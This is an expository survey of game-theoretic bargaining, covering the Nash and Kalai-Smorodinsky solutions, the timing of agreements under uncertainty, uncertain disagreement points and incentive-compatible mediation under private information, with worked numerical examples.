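# Bargaining under uncertainty and logical uncertainty: why deals fail and whether probabilistic acceptance helps

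## The bargaining problem and its two classic solutions, 1950 to 1975

A bargaining problem arises when more than one possible deal would leave two agents both better off than no deal. Suppose a seller would accept anything over $6,000 for a boat, and the only buyer in town would pay up to $9,000. Any price in between benefits both, and their combined gain is always $3,000. Each dollar off the price moves a dollar of that gain from the seller to the buyer, so they disagree about the price even though both want a sale. If they never agree on a price, neither gains anything.

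Game theorists have studied such situations mathematically since 1950, asking which deal two reasonable agents would strike and why agents so often fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. Strikes, lawsuits and wars use up things that the parties could have divided between them. Many explanations rely on uncertainty. An agent may not know what the other wants, how the other thinks, or what follows from facts they both know. Proposed remedies range from signing early, before anyone knows who will be lucky, to refusing unfair offers only some of the time. This work shares a small vocabulary, much of which comes from two short papers, one from 1950 and one from 1975.

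### Payoffs, scales and lotteries

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, represented bargaining geometrically. Each deal the two agents could make is a point whose coordinates are its worth to agent 1 and its worth to agent 2. These points form the feasible set. Another point, the disagreement point, shows what both agents receive if they make no deal. A deal needs both agents' consent, so either can cause disagreement by refusing. A bargaining problem, in the technical sense, consists of the feasible set and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes a consequence of this definition that critics have disliked: two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point count as the same problem and must have the same solution, however much they differ otherwise.

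An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available change would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. In the boat example, a sale at any price between $6,000 and $9,000 is Pareto efficient, and failing to sell is not. Efficiency therefore rules out walking away but doesn't determine the price. Baumann (2022) similarly notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that when agents can share a surplus in many ways, it is not obvious what counts as cooperation.

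The numbers on the two axes are expected utilities, which Nash took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent has an expected utility function if we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. Nash's example was a Mr Smith who expects a new Buick, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. Suppose we set Smith's utility at 0 for no car and 1 for the Cadillac. If he is indifferent between a certain Buick and a 70 per cent chance of the Cadillac, then the Buick has utility 0.7.

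However, our choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, because a utility scale has no fixed zero or unit. If u describes Smith's preferences, then so does au + b, for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Nash put each agent's zero at disagreement, which is convenient, but the units remain arbitrary, so nobody can tell from the graph whether agent 1 gains more than agent 2.

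Agents can also agree on gambles as deals. For example, two heirs may inherit one painting that they cannot cut in half. If the only deals are to give it to one or to the other, the feasible points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and neither treats the heirs alike. But they can also agree to toss a coin, which is worth (0.5, 0.5) before the toss. They can reach every point on the line between the two original deals by changing the odds. The same holds for any pair of deals, so once agents may agree on lotteries, the feasible set contains the whole line between any two of its points. Such a set is called convex. Nash said explicitly that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who benefits. Without convexity, his solution could give two answers to one problem.

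### Nash's four axioms and the product

Nash did not begin by modelling offers and counteroffers. He listed conditions that a sensible outcome should meet, and showed that only one rule meets them all. In the form that later writers use, there are four:

- Efficiency: the outcome is Pareto efficient.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the agents trade places, both gain the same amount.
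- Scale invariance: a change in the zero or unit of an agent's utility scale alters the numbers and leaves the deal as it was.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the agents would choose some deal from a large set, and other deals then drop out, they still choose it.

The rule that satisfies all four goes by the name of the Nash solution. It is the feasible deal (x₁, x₂) that maximises

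(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂)

where (d₁, d₂) is the disagreement point, so that each bracket is one agent's gain from the deal. Scale invariance makes a product plausible from the outset. Doubling all of agent 1's utilities doubles every product, and the deal that was on top stays on top. Rules that compare the agents' gains directly lack this property. The egalitarian rule, under which both agents gain the same number of units, is an example. Kıbrıs applies it to a negotiation over a tariff between 0 and 1, where one side's utility rises with the tariff and the other's falls at the same rate. The egalitarian tariff is 1/2. If the second side's utilities are doubled on paper, with its preferences exactly as before, the egalitarian tariff becomes 2/3.

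The proof that the four axioms force the product is short. Scale invariance lets us put the disagreement point at (0, 0) and stretch both scales until the deal with the largest product sits at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have coordinates that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that point and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which contradicts the assumption that (1, 1) has the largest. The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, and we can enclose it in a big square that has one side along that line and treats the agents symmetrically. In the square, symmetry and efficiency leave (1, 1) as the only possible answer. Since the feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), independence of irrelevant alternatives makes (1, 1) the answer for the feasible set as well.

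In Nash's own example, two people, Bill and Jack, can barter nine small items but have no money. At the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so passing it to Jack lowers the sum of their gains. But if Bill kept it, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would be only 56. Giving up the ball reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and raises Jack's by a quarter. Because the units used to measure each person's gains are arbitrary, the Nash solution can depend only on proportions of this kind.

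The Nash solution also depends on attitudes to risk. In the tariff negotiation, suppose the country that wants a high tariff t has utility √t instead of t. It is then risk-averse, meaning it prefers a guaranteed tariff to a gamble with the same average. Kıbrıs shows that the Nash solution falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The possible tariffs and the country's ranking of them are unchanged, so it gets a lower tariff only because it is more risk-averse than its opponent.

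### Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has met much more resistance than efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, trace the criticism to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. They also quote William Thomson, who thought that his fellow economists had probably adopted the Nash solution because it is easy to calculate, not because of its axioms.

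*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed a rival solution because the Nash solution can give an agent less when that agent's prospects improve. Its example, which the notes *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015) reproduce, compares two problems with disagreement at (0, 0). In the smaller one, the agents can reach (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and all lotteries among them, and the Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). The larger one replaces (0.75, 0.75) with (1, 0.7), which enlarges the feasible set. Whatever payoff agent 1 insists on, the best that remains for agent 2 is at least as good as before and usually better. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), and agent 2's payoff drops from 0.75 to 0.7.

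Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced the fourth with monotonicity. Suppose the feasible set grows while the most that agent 1 could hope to get stays the same. Then agent 2 must not lose by the change, and likewise with the agents reversed. "The most an agent could hope to get" has a precise meaning here. It is that agent's highest payoff among the deals that leave the other no worse off than disagreement. Write it m₁ for agent 1 and m₂ for agent 2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient deal at which

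(x₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂)

so that each agent gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. On the graph, one draws a straight line from the disagreement point towards (m₁, m₂) and stops at the edge of the feasible set. Raiffa had already proposed this rule in 1953, though the name of the later authors stuck to it.

Their uniqueness proof starts from a smaller symmetric set inside the feasible set, whereas Nash's starts from a larger one containing it. After rescaling so that disagreement is (0, 0) and both maxima are 1, the proposed solution has equal coordinates. The smaller set consists of that point, the disagreement point, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the lotteries among them. It is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency select the proposed point. The full feasible set contains this set and has the same maxima, so by monotonicity neither agent can get less in the full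 set. The proposed point is also efficient there, so neither agent can get more without the other getting less, and the solution must be the same point.

In the larger of the two problems above, agent 2 now gets about 0.77 instead of 0.7, and so does agent 1.

### One problem, two answers

The two rules choose different deals in a simple problem. Suppose disagreement gives (0, 0) and the agents can reach (0, 1), (1, 0.5), (1, 0) and any lottery among these and disagreement. Each agent can get at most 1. The efficient deals lie on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5), where x₂ = 1 − x₁/2. Along this line, agent 1 gains two units for every unit agent 2 gives up.

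The Nash solution maximises the product x₁(1 − x₁/2). This product rises until x₁ reaches 1, where the line ends, so the Nash solution is (1, 0.5), with a product of 0.5. In the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the payoffs must be equal because both maxima are 1. Solving x₁ = 1 − x₁/2 gives (2/3, 2/3), with a product of 4/9.

Each agent has a reasonable argument for the solution it prefers. Agent 1 can argue that moving from (2/3, 2/3) to the Nash solution, (1, 0.5), raises its own gain by half and lowers agent 2's by only a quarter. Agent 2 can reply that each agent's maximum possible gain is 1, and that the Nash solution gives agent 1 all of that maximum but agent 2 only half. Neither agent has made a mistake, since they accept the same three axioms and disagree only about the fourth.

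Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, shows that when both agents' maxima are scaled to 1, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky points can be at most √5/6, or about 0.37, apart. They are that far apart in this example, which he draws with the agents' axes exchanged. In his view, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution ignores the stronger agent's advantage here, and the Nash solution perhaps overemphasises it. He also computes the outcome of a third rule, again due to Raiffa, under which the agents divide the gains in very small steps and revise their best cases as they go. This outcome lies between the other two, at about (0.8, 0.6).

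Monotonicity does not settle the matter in agent 2's favour. If a regulation caps agent 1's payoff at 2/3, the deal (2/3, 2/3) is still available, but agent 1's maximum payoff has shrunk, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (1/2, 3/4). Agent 1 loses because of the removal of deals that the pair were not going to make, which Nash's fourth axiom forbids. When the cap is lifted, the feasible set grows and agent 2 falls from 3/4 to 2/3. Kalai and Smorodinsky's axiom does not cover this case, since agent 1's maximum has changed, but agent 2 may well have the same complaint that they had against Nash's solution. Kıbrıs describes a stronger axiom under which no agent ever loses when the feasible set grows. The egalitarian rule satisfies it, but it requires treating the two agents' utility units as comparable.

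### Two games for reaching a deal

The axioms describe where bargaining should end but not how the agents get there. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) explained that a solution can be derived either from axioms or from a model of the negotiation as a game in which each player chooses moves for its own benefit. Two such games recur throughout the literature.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a fixed sum, say $10, with a responder, who accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, and there is no second round. A responder who cares only about money and decides after seeing the offer should take $1 over nothing, and a proposer who expects this will offer $1. In laboratory experiments, however, people often refuse such offers.

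In the demand game, which Nash introduced in 1953, both players simultaneously name the payoff they want. If some feasible deal satisfies both demands, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs. The game has many equilibria, which are pairs of demands from which neither player would gain by deviating alone. Every efficient division that both players prefer to disagreement is an equilibrium. If I expect you to demand $7 of the $10, my best demand is $3, and if you expect me to demand $3, your best demand is $7.

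Nash narrowed down the equilibria by giving incompatible demands some chance of going through. As Kıbrıs recounts it, the equilibrium converges on the Nash solution as this chance goes to zero. The reason is roughly as follows. Suppose both players get zero if they disagree, and the chance of success falls steeply as their demands move beyond the feasible set. Each player's expected payoff is then its demand times the chance that the pair of demands succeeds. At the pair that maximizes the product of the two demands and this chance, neither player can do better by changing its own demand. As the chance that incompatible demands succeed goes to zero, this pair approaches the feasible pair with the largest product. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky reached the same solution in 1986 from a game of alternating offers, in the limit where the players are very patient.

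Without the blur, bargaining can fail in the example above. Suppose agent 1 thinks the Nash solution is right and demands 1, while agent 2 thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is right and demands 2/3. If agent 1 gets 1, agent 2 can get at most 0.5, so no feasible deal meets both demands. Both agents get 0, though either solution would have given each of them at least half of its maximum payoff. They also both get 0 in the ultimatum game if agent 1 proposes (1, 0.5) and agent 2 rejects anything below 2/3.

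In 1986, Eric van Damme proposed a game that addresses this clash. Each agent names a solution instead of a number. If the two solutions conflict, the game removes every outcome that gives either agent more than it claimed, applies both solutions to what is left, and repeats. In the example, agent 2 first claims 2/3. With its payoff capped there, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it only 4/7, then 8/15, then 16/31, and so on towards 1/2. The Nash solution stays at (1, 0.5) because that point is never removed. Kıbrıs reports that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both agents to name the Nash solution. However, the agents must first agree to play the game, and agent 2 has a reason to decline if it can foresee the result.

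### What the agents may not know

Nash assumed that the two bargainers are equally skilled and that each fully knows the other's tastes and preferences. Real agents may be uncertain in at least four ways, which need to be treated differently.

Bargainers may be uncertain about the same external facts. For example, two companies dividing the rights to an oil field may not know how much oil it holds. Neither knows more than the other, and both can put the same odds on each possible amount.

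An agent may be uncertain about the other's preferences. The boat's buyer knows what the boat is worth to him, and the seller does not. Such private information, which is relevant to the deal but known to only one agent, gives agents a motive to misrepresent themselves. In the tariff negotiation, if the other side reports a linear utility, the risk-averse country gets a tariff of 1/3 by reporting its own utility truthfully and 1/2 by pretending to be indifferent to risk. Kıbrıs shows that each side does better by posing as indifferent to risk, whatever the other reports, even when everyone knows which side wants the tariff high.

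An agent may also be uncertain about how the other reasons, including which deal it considers fair, how stubborn it is, and what it expects its opponent to do. Agents who knew each other's payoffs perfectly could still make the incompatible demands of 1 and 2/3. Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, gave each player a probability distribution over the other's strategies and derived the Nash solution from three conditions on how the players form these beliefs, so the derivation doesn't apply to players who form them differently.

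Finally, logical uncertainty concerns facts that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not yet computed. For example, two agents may sign a contract that pays out according to whether a particular 400-digit number is prime, without knowing whether it is. They could find out by calculation, without any new information from outside. Standard expected utility theory does not naturally accommodate such doubts, because a perfectly coherent agent gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what it knows. Logical uncertainty can also overlap with uncertainty about how the other agent reasons. An agent with a complete copy of the other's program has all the information it needs to predict the other's choice, but may lack the time to run it.

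Under uncertainty, whether an arrangement is efficient can depend on when one judges it. An arrangement here is a rule that fixes what happens in every possible case. Economists judge it ex ante (before anyone learns anything), interim (after each agent learns its own private information) or ex post (after everything is known). An arrangement is ex ante efficient if no other available arrangement raises one agent's ex ante expected payoff without lowering the other's. It is interim efficient if no other available arrangement is better for one agent given some private information it might have, and worse for neither agent given any private information they might have. It is ex post efficient if, in every possible case, no other outcome would help one agent without hurting the other. If the same arrangements are available at all three times, ex ante efficiency implies interim efficiency, which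 implies ex post efficiency, but the reverse implications fail.

For example, suppose a storm will destroy the crop on exactly one of two farmers' farms, with equal chances. The lucky farmer will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other none, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he ends up with. If they share nothing, the outcome is ex post efficient, since any sack for the unlucky farmer must come from the lucky one. But it is not ex ante efficient, because each farmer's expected utility is 5 (an even chance of 10 or 0), and promising beforehand to split the harvest equally would give each of them √50, about 7.1, whichever farm the storm hit.

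Now suppose the first farmer learns privately, before they sign, that the storm will miss him. He gets 10 by keeping his grain and 7.1 by sharing it, so he refuses. No other arrangement would get him to agree without making someone worse off. To leave him with 10, it must let him keep every sack when he is spared. To leave the second farmer with an expected 5, it must give that farmer every sack in the other case, so nothing is shared. Sharing nothing is therefore interim efficient, and the farmers miss a deal that both would have signed the day before.

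## Bargaining before or after shared uncertainty is resolved: work from 1981 onward

The two farmers missed their deal because one of them learned something in secret. Even if neither agent has private information and both will learn the same facts at the same time, they still have to choose whether to settle now or wait. Under either of the classic solutions, waiting can leave both of them much worse off.

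### A tank of water and a coin

Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide a tank of water, and neither gets any until they do. A fair coin decides how much the water will be worth to each of them. On heads, the full tank will be worth 100 to agent 1 and 20 to agent 2, and on tails these values are swapped. Half the tank will be worth half as much to each agent.

If they wait and the coin lands heads, agent 1 gets a payoff of 100s from a share s of the water, and agent 2 gets 20(1 − s) from the rest. The Nash solution maximises the product of these payoffs, 2,000s(1 − s), so s = 1/2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives each agent half the tank, because each then gets the same fraction, half, of the most it could have gained. The payoffs are (50, 10) on heads and (10, 50) on tails, so before the toss each agent expects 30.

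If they bargain before the toss, a deal is a plan that gives agent 1 a share s on heads and a share t on tails. The expected payoffs are

50s + 10t for agent 1, and 10(1 − s) + 50(1 − t) for agent 2.

The efficient plans lie on two line segments, one from (0, 60) to (50, 50) and the other from (50, 50) to (60, 0). Agent 2 gets the tank whatever happens at (0, 60), while the whole tank goes to whoever values it more at (50, 50). The problem is the same if the agents trade places, so both solutions select (50, 50), and each agent expects 50 instead of 30.

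The equal split is ex post efficient, but it leaves out a trade between heads and tails. On heads, agent 1 gains five units for every unit agent 2 gives up, and on tails the roles are reversed. If agent 2 gives up one unit on heads and agent 1 gives up one on tails, each gains five in one case and loses one in the other, for an average gain of two. They can repeat this trade ten times before the agent giving up water runs out, which accounts for the missing 20.

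If both agents had cash and the figures were in dollars, they could wait for the toss without a problem. On heads, agent 1 would get the tank and pay agent 2 $50. Waiting is a problem here because the agents have only water to trade, and the one who needs compensating has little use for it.

If the coin lands heads, the early deal gives agent 2 nothing, while a new negotiation would give it 10. If agent 2 can still withhold its consent, it will do so and ask for half the tank. The early deal is therefore worth 50 to each agent only if something binds the loser, such as a court or a deposit worth more than 10 to whoever forfeits it. The same holds if the unknown is a mathematical fact that neither agent has yet computed, a case close to the one Stuart Armstrong raised in a forum post on unknown games.

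*Preemption or Wait and See* models commitments that each party makes alone, rather than a plan that binds both. Two parties will share a surplus of random size, and each may commit to a demand in advance or wait to see the surplus. Early demands can add up to more than the surplus, in which case negotiations break down. Even so, when the uncertainty is small enough, each party does better by committing early, whatever the other does.

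### Agents who disagree about when to bargain

Both agents in the water example want to settle early, but in other cases agents may disagree about whether to do so. Suppose that on heads two agents will divide 100 units as they like. On tails they will get two licences, one worth 90 that only agent 1 can use and one worth 10 that only agent 2 can use. Either way, they get nothing unless both sign.

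If they wait, both classic solutions give (50, 50) on heads and (90, 10) on tails, an average of (70, 30). If they bargain beforehand, the Nash solution gives an average of (50, 50), because they promise 90 of the 100 units on heads to agent 2 to make up for its poor prospects on tails. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about (63, 37). Under either rule agent 1 prefers to wait and agent 2 prefers to settle now, so agents who have already agreed on a rule for dividing their gains can still disagree about when to bargain.

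Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, worked out which rules avoid this. Write F(S) for the deal that a rule selects from the feasible set S. Suppose the feasible set will turn out to be S with probability p and T otherwise. The expected payoffs of all the plans that the agents could make beforehand form a set of their own, pS + (1 − p)T. A rule is linear if, for all such cases,

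F(pS + (1 − p)T) = pF(S) + (1 − p)F(T).

The left side is what the agents expect if they settle early, and the right side is what they expect if they wait. The timing effect is any difference between them. Myerson proved that a linear rule that always selects a Pareto efficient deal must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a weighted sum of payoffs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the same weights for every feasible set.

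Fixed weights are enough because the agents can maximise the weighted sum of their payoffs separately for heads and tails. The weighted sum of their expected payoffs is p times the weighted sum on heads plus (1 − p) times the weighted sum on tails, and their plan for heads does not limit their plan for tails. They would therefore choose the same actions if they applied the rule after the toss. With equal weights, the water goes to whoever values it more, whether they apply the rule before or after the toss.

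The trade in water suggests why no other kind of rule works. Suppose a rule picks a deal on heads where agent 1 could gain five units for each unit agent 2 gives up, and a deal on tails where the rate is one for one. Both agents would then benefit from some exchange between heads and tails, so the pair of deals is inefficient before the coin is tossed, and an efficient rule applied then would have chosen something else. To avoid this, the rule must stop at the same rate of exchange in every problem, which amounts to giving the two agents' payoffs fixed weights. Ties need separate treatment. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022), in *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions*, showed that for two agents the rules meeting Myerson's conditions are the utilitarian ones with what they call "egalitarian tie-breaking".

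Concavity is a weaker requirement than linearity. A rule is concave if early settlement gives each agent at least as much as waiting, so that nobody has a reason to delay. Neither classic solution is concave, as the example of the licences shows. Myerson's second theorem is that an efficient, concave rule that also satisfies Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives must be utilitarian or egalitarian. Neither kind of rule is scale invariant.

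### Perles and Maschler's solution

A third option is to keep scale invariance and give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Perles and Maschler (1981), in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, observed that the points of a feasible set often stand for expectations about uncertain events. The set then changes as the events unfold, and an agent may gain by stalling. They looked for a solution whose followers always prefer to agree at once, and the condition they used was superadditivity:

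F(S + T) ≥ F(S) + F(T) for both agents.

Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, defines S + T as the set of all points obtained by adding a deal from S to a deal from T, and adds the disagreement points as well. Superadditivity therefore guarantees that each agent gets at least as much from negotiating two problems together as from negotiating them separately. Together with scale invariance, it also guarantees concavity, because we can multiply all payoffs in S by p and all payoffs in T by 1 − p before adding them.

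*The Maschler-Perles Solution* (Rosenmüller, 2004) describes the solution it is named after as the only superadditive one with the usual covariance properties. Two points start at opposite ends of the efficient frontier and move towards each other, and the solution is where they meet. As each point moves, one agent's payoff rises and the other's falls, and the product of these two rates stays at a fixed value, the same for both points. The time a point takes to cross a straight piece of the frontier is therefore proportional to the square root of the product of the piece's width and height. Doubling agent 1's utilities multiplies all these times by the same factor, so the points still meet at the same deal.

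In the water example, each of the two pieces of the frontier measures 50 by 10, so the points meet at the corner, (50, 50). With the licences, the frontier before the toss is a straight line from (45, 55) to (95, 5), and the points meet halfway, at (70, 30). This is what the agents would expect from waiting, so they no longer disagree about timing. But the loser still regrets the deal. Agent 2 gets no water after heads, and superadditivity gives it no reason to honour the plan.

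The drawback of Perles and Maschler's solution is that it is very sensitive to deals that nobody makes. Suppose two agents divide 100 units and a regulation caps agent 1's payoff at 50. The Nash solution stays at (50, 50), the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (33, 67), and Perles and Maschler's solution moves to (25, 75), the midpoint of the remaining frontier.

The Perles-Maschler solution is also a two-player solution. Perles (1982), in *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games*, showed that its axioms contradict one another with three players. Calvo Ramón and Gutierrez (1994), in *Extension of the Perles-Maschler Solution to N-Person Bargaining Games*, generalised the moving points to larger groups, but by Perles's theorem no such extension can keep all the axioms. Thomson remarks that the solution has played no role in the recent literature.

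### When nobody knows what disagreement will bring

Sometimes the agents know which deals they can make and are unsure what will happen if they make none. A couple negotiating a divorce settlement may know what they own but not how a judge would divide it. Thomson and Chun (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, studied this case. Their central axiom, disagreement point concavity, has the same shape as Myerson's. If the disagreement point will be d with probability p and e otherwise, then

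F(S, pd + (1 − p)e) ≥ pF(S, d) + (1 − p)F(S, e) for both agents.

In words, each agent should do at least as well by settling now, using the average disagreement point, as by waiting to learn which disagreement point is real.

The weighted egalitarian rules satisfy this axiom. Each rule starts at the disagreement point and raises both payoffs in a fixed ratio until they reach the frontier. Suppose the payoffs can rise 60 steps from d and 40 from e. Since the feasible set is convex, they can rise at least 50 steps from the midpoint of d and e, so neither agent can gain by waiting.

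The Nash solution satisfies the axiom only in part. Suppose the agents are dividing 100 units and disagreement gives (40, 0) or (0, 0) with equal chances. Waiting leads to (70, 30) or (50, 50), an average of (60, 40). Settling now, using the expected disagreement point (20, 0), also gives (60, 40). Timing has no effect when the frontier is straight. Now take the earlier problem on which the two classic solutions differed, with payoffs multiplied by 100. Agent 1 can get at most 100, and agent 2 can get at most 100 minus half of what agent 1 gets. Suppose disagreement will give (20, 0) or (20, 20) with equal chances.

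| Rule | If disagreement gives (20, 0) | If disagreement gives (20, 20) | Average from waiting | Settling now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (100, 50) | (90, 55) | (95, 52.5) | (100, 50) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (75.4, 62.3) | (70.9, 64.5) | (73.1, 63.4) | (73.3, 63.3) |
| Egalitarian | (80, 60) | (66.7, 66.7) | (73.3, 63.3) | (73.3, 63.3) |

Under the Nash solution, agent 2 prefers to wait. Agent 1 already gets its maximum of 100, so it cannot gain if the news is bad for agent 2, but it loses 10 if the news is good. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives agent 2 a reason to wait, though a very slight one.

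Kapeller and Steinerberger used the same frontier and the same average disagreement point to show how an agent might exploit this. In their example, a divorcing couple apply a bargaining solution to everything except a vase, which a court awards at random. The ruling shifts the disagreement point a small distance ε in a random direction. On a scale where agent 1's maximum is 1, agent 1 loses about 0.35ε on average from each such dispute under the Nash solution, and agent 2 gains about 0.17ε. Agent 2 can then gain again by disputing other items, such as the cutlery. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution agent 2 also gains, but only in proportion to ε², so small disputes are hardly worth taking to court. The model assumes litigation is free, so even modest legal fees would remove much of the incentive.

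Weaker conditions again allow the Nash solution. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, characterised a family of "linear solutions" that includes both the Nash and the egalitarian solutions. Peters and van Damme (1991), in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*, derived the Nash solution mainly from the requirement that the agreed deal stay the same when the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. Agents who follow such a rule can sign a partial agreement without changing the final deal.

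All this assumes that the agents can put odds on the possible disagreement points. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, assumed instead that each agent looks only at the smaller of its two possible gains. If agent 1's smaller gain comes under d and agent 2's comes under e, each can give the other a little in the case where its own gain is larger, and both smaller gains rise. An efficient rule leaves no such trade available, so it must give all agents their smaller gains in the same case. They proved that the rules that do this are those that follow a rising path, possibly curved, from the disagreement point to the frontier. They also showed that if each agent looks only at its larger gain, no rule is efficient in the corresponding sense.

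### Where the weights come from

The argument for fixed weights is that they make the early plan and the late decision agree, but this doesn't determine which weights to use. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, points out that an expected utility function cannot supply them because its unit is arbitrary. If declared utilities were just added up, agents could manipulate the sum by multiplying their own by a large number.

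How much this matters depends on the case. With the water and a fair coin, any weights whose ratio is below five to one produce the same (50, 50). With the licences, weights of 1.01 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2 give (95, 5), and swapping them gives (45, 55). Linear rules can also give extreme results. For example, a rule that always picks agent 1's favourite deal, and uses agent 2's preferences only to break ties, is linear and efficient.

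An agent may also have good reason to reject weights that look fair. Suppose the coin that determines who needs the water lands heads nine times in ten. With equal weights, the tank still goes to whoever values it more, so agent 1 expects 90 and agent 2 expects 10. Agent 2 expects 14 if they wait until after the toss and split the tank equally, so it will not agree to equal weights beforehand.

The agents could let an early bargain settle the weights. With the biased coin, the Nash solution applied before the toss gives (70, 14), which amounts to counting each unit of agent 2's payoff five times. But these weights are fixed only from the moment of the bargain, and an even earlier bargain might have been better for both agents. Suppose the agents know that the coin is biased nine to one but don't yet know which way. If they bargain after learning the direction of the bias but before the toss,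 they get (70, 14) or (14, 70), so each expects 42. If they wait for the toss, each expects 30, as with the fair coin. Each expects 50 only if they settle before learning the direction of the bias.

Pivato justifies equal weights by considering a person who must choose a single rule for a long random series of future bargaining problems, and who is equally likely to occupy each position in every one. For a certain class of such series, Pivato shows that this person would choose the plain sum. Among rules that don't depend on the choice of utility scale, they would choose the relative utilitarian solution, which scales each agent's gains to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at that agent's maximum and then adds them. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, reached the same solution by keeping three of Nash's axioms and replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives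 with a weakened form of linearity.

The weakening matters because the weights in relative utilitarianism change with the feasible set. Once the coin has landed in the water example, every division of the whole tank gives a scaled sum of 1. If the agents break the tie with an equal split, each expects 30 again.

Another long-standing objection to utilitarian rules involves a coin toss between two heirs. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, notes that an arbitrator who maximises expected utility can never strictly prefer tossing a coin for an indivisible item to both possible outcomes of the toss. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions select the toss, and many people prefer it too. Peitler thinks it appeals to them for other reasons: they may value a public toss as a procedure, it breaks ties, and it restrains a biased arbitrator. To test the intuition, he suggests imagining that the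 arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. That removes some of the appeal, though an heir who learns that the weights ruled her out from the start may still feel she was owed a chance.

Finally, both agents have so far agreed on the odds, so they have calculated expected payoffs from the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) stress that the two theorems commonly used to defend utilitarian sums do not extend well to Savage's framework, in which probabilities are part of each person's own preferences. In the water example, suppose the coin is fair, but each agent is convinced that the other has a nine in ten chance of being the one who needs the tank. Each then values the early plan at 10 and waiting at 14, so both refuse a plan that is worth 50 to each of them at the true odds.

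## Why private information can make efficient trade impossible: results from 1967 onward

An agent with private information may get a better deal by lying about it, as in the tariff negotiation. In some ordinary situations, any procedure that removes this incentive to lie also prevents some deals that would have benefited both agents.

### Types and honest reports

John Harsanyi introduced the standard model of games with private information in a series of papers that began in 1967. An agent's type is all the relevant information that only it knows. Each agent knows its own type but can only assign probabilities to the other's, and both agents derive these from the same initial probabilities. An agent's strategy specifies what it would do for each type it could have. Two strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if neither agent, whatever its type, expects to gain by acting differently.

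Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, illustrates the difficulty with an object worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $100 or $20 to a buyer. Each value has probability one half, independently of the other agent's. Myerson calls the $0 seller and the $100 buyer "weak", because they would accept more prices, and the other two types "strong". Trade can benefit both agents unless both are strong.

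Suppose a mediator asks both agents for their values and recommends the price halfway between them whenever the buyer's is higher. If the buyer is honest, a weak seller who tells the truth sells for $10 or $50 with equal probability, so he expects $30. If he claims to be strong, he sells for $90 half the time and expects $45. He will therefore lie, and so will a weak buyer. If both are weak and both lie, the seller reports $80 and the buyer reports $20, so the mediator recommends no trade.

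A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' messages into outcomes. It is incentive compatible if honest reporting is an equilibrium, so that each agent does best by telling the truth when it expects the other to do so. Splitting the difference fails this test. To find a mechanism that passes, Myerson changes two numbers: the price y that a strong buyer pays a weak seller, and the probability q that they trade at all. A weak buyer and a strong seller get the mirror image of these terms, and two weak agents always trade at $50. The weak seller will be honest if

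0.5qy + 0.5(50) ≥ 0.5q(100 − y).

The strong buyer won't pay more than $20, and at y = 20 the inequality means q can be at most 5/6. The mediator must therefore block one in six trades between a weak agent and a strong one, even though both would gain. This means an agent that poses as strong risks losing a trade, and without that risk the weak agents would go back to lying. On average the agents miss a worthwhile trade one time in twelve.

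The mediator must also keep each report confidential. A weak seller who learned that the buyer had reported being weak could claim to be strong and expect 5/6 of $80, about $67, instead of $50.

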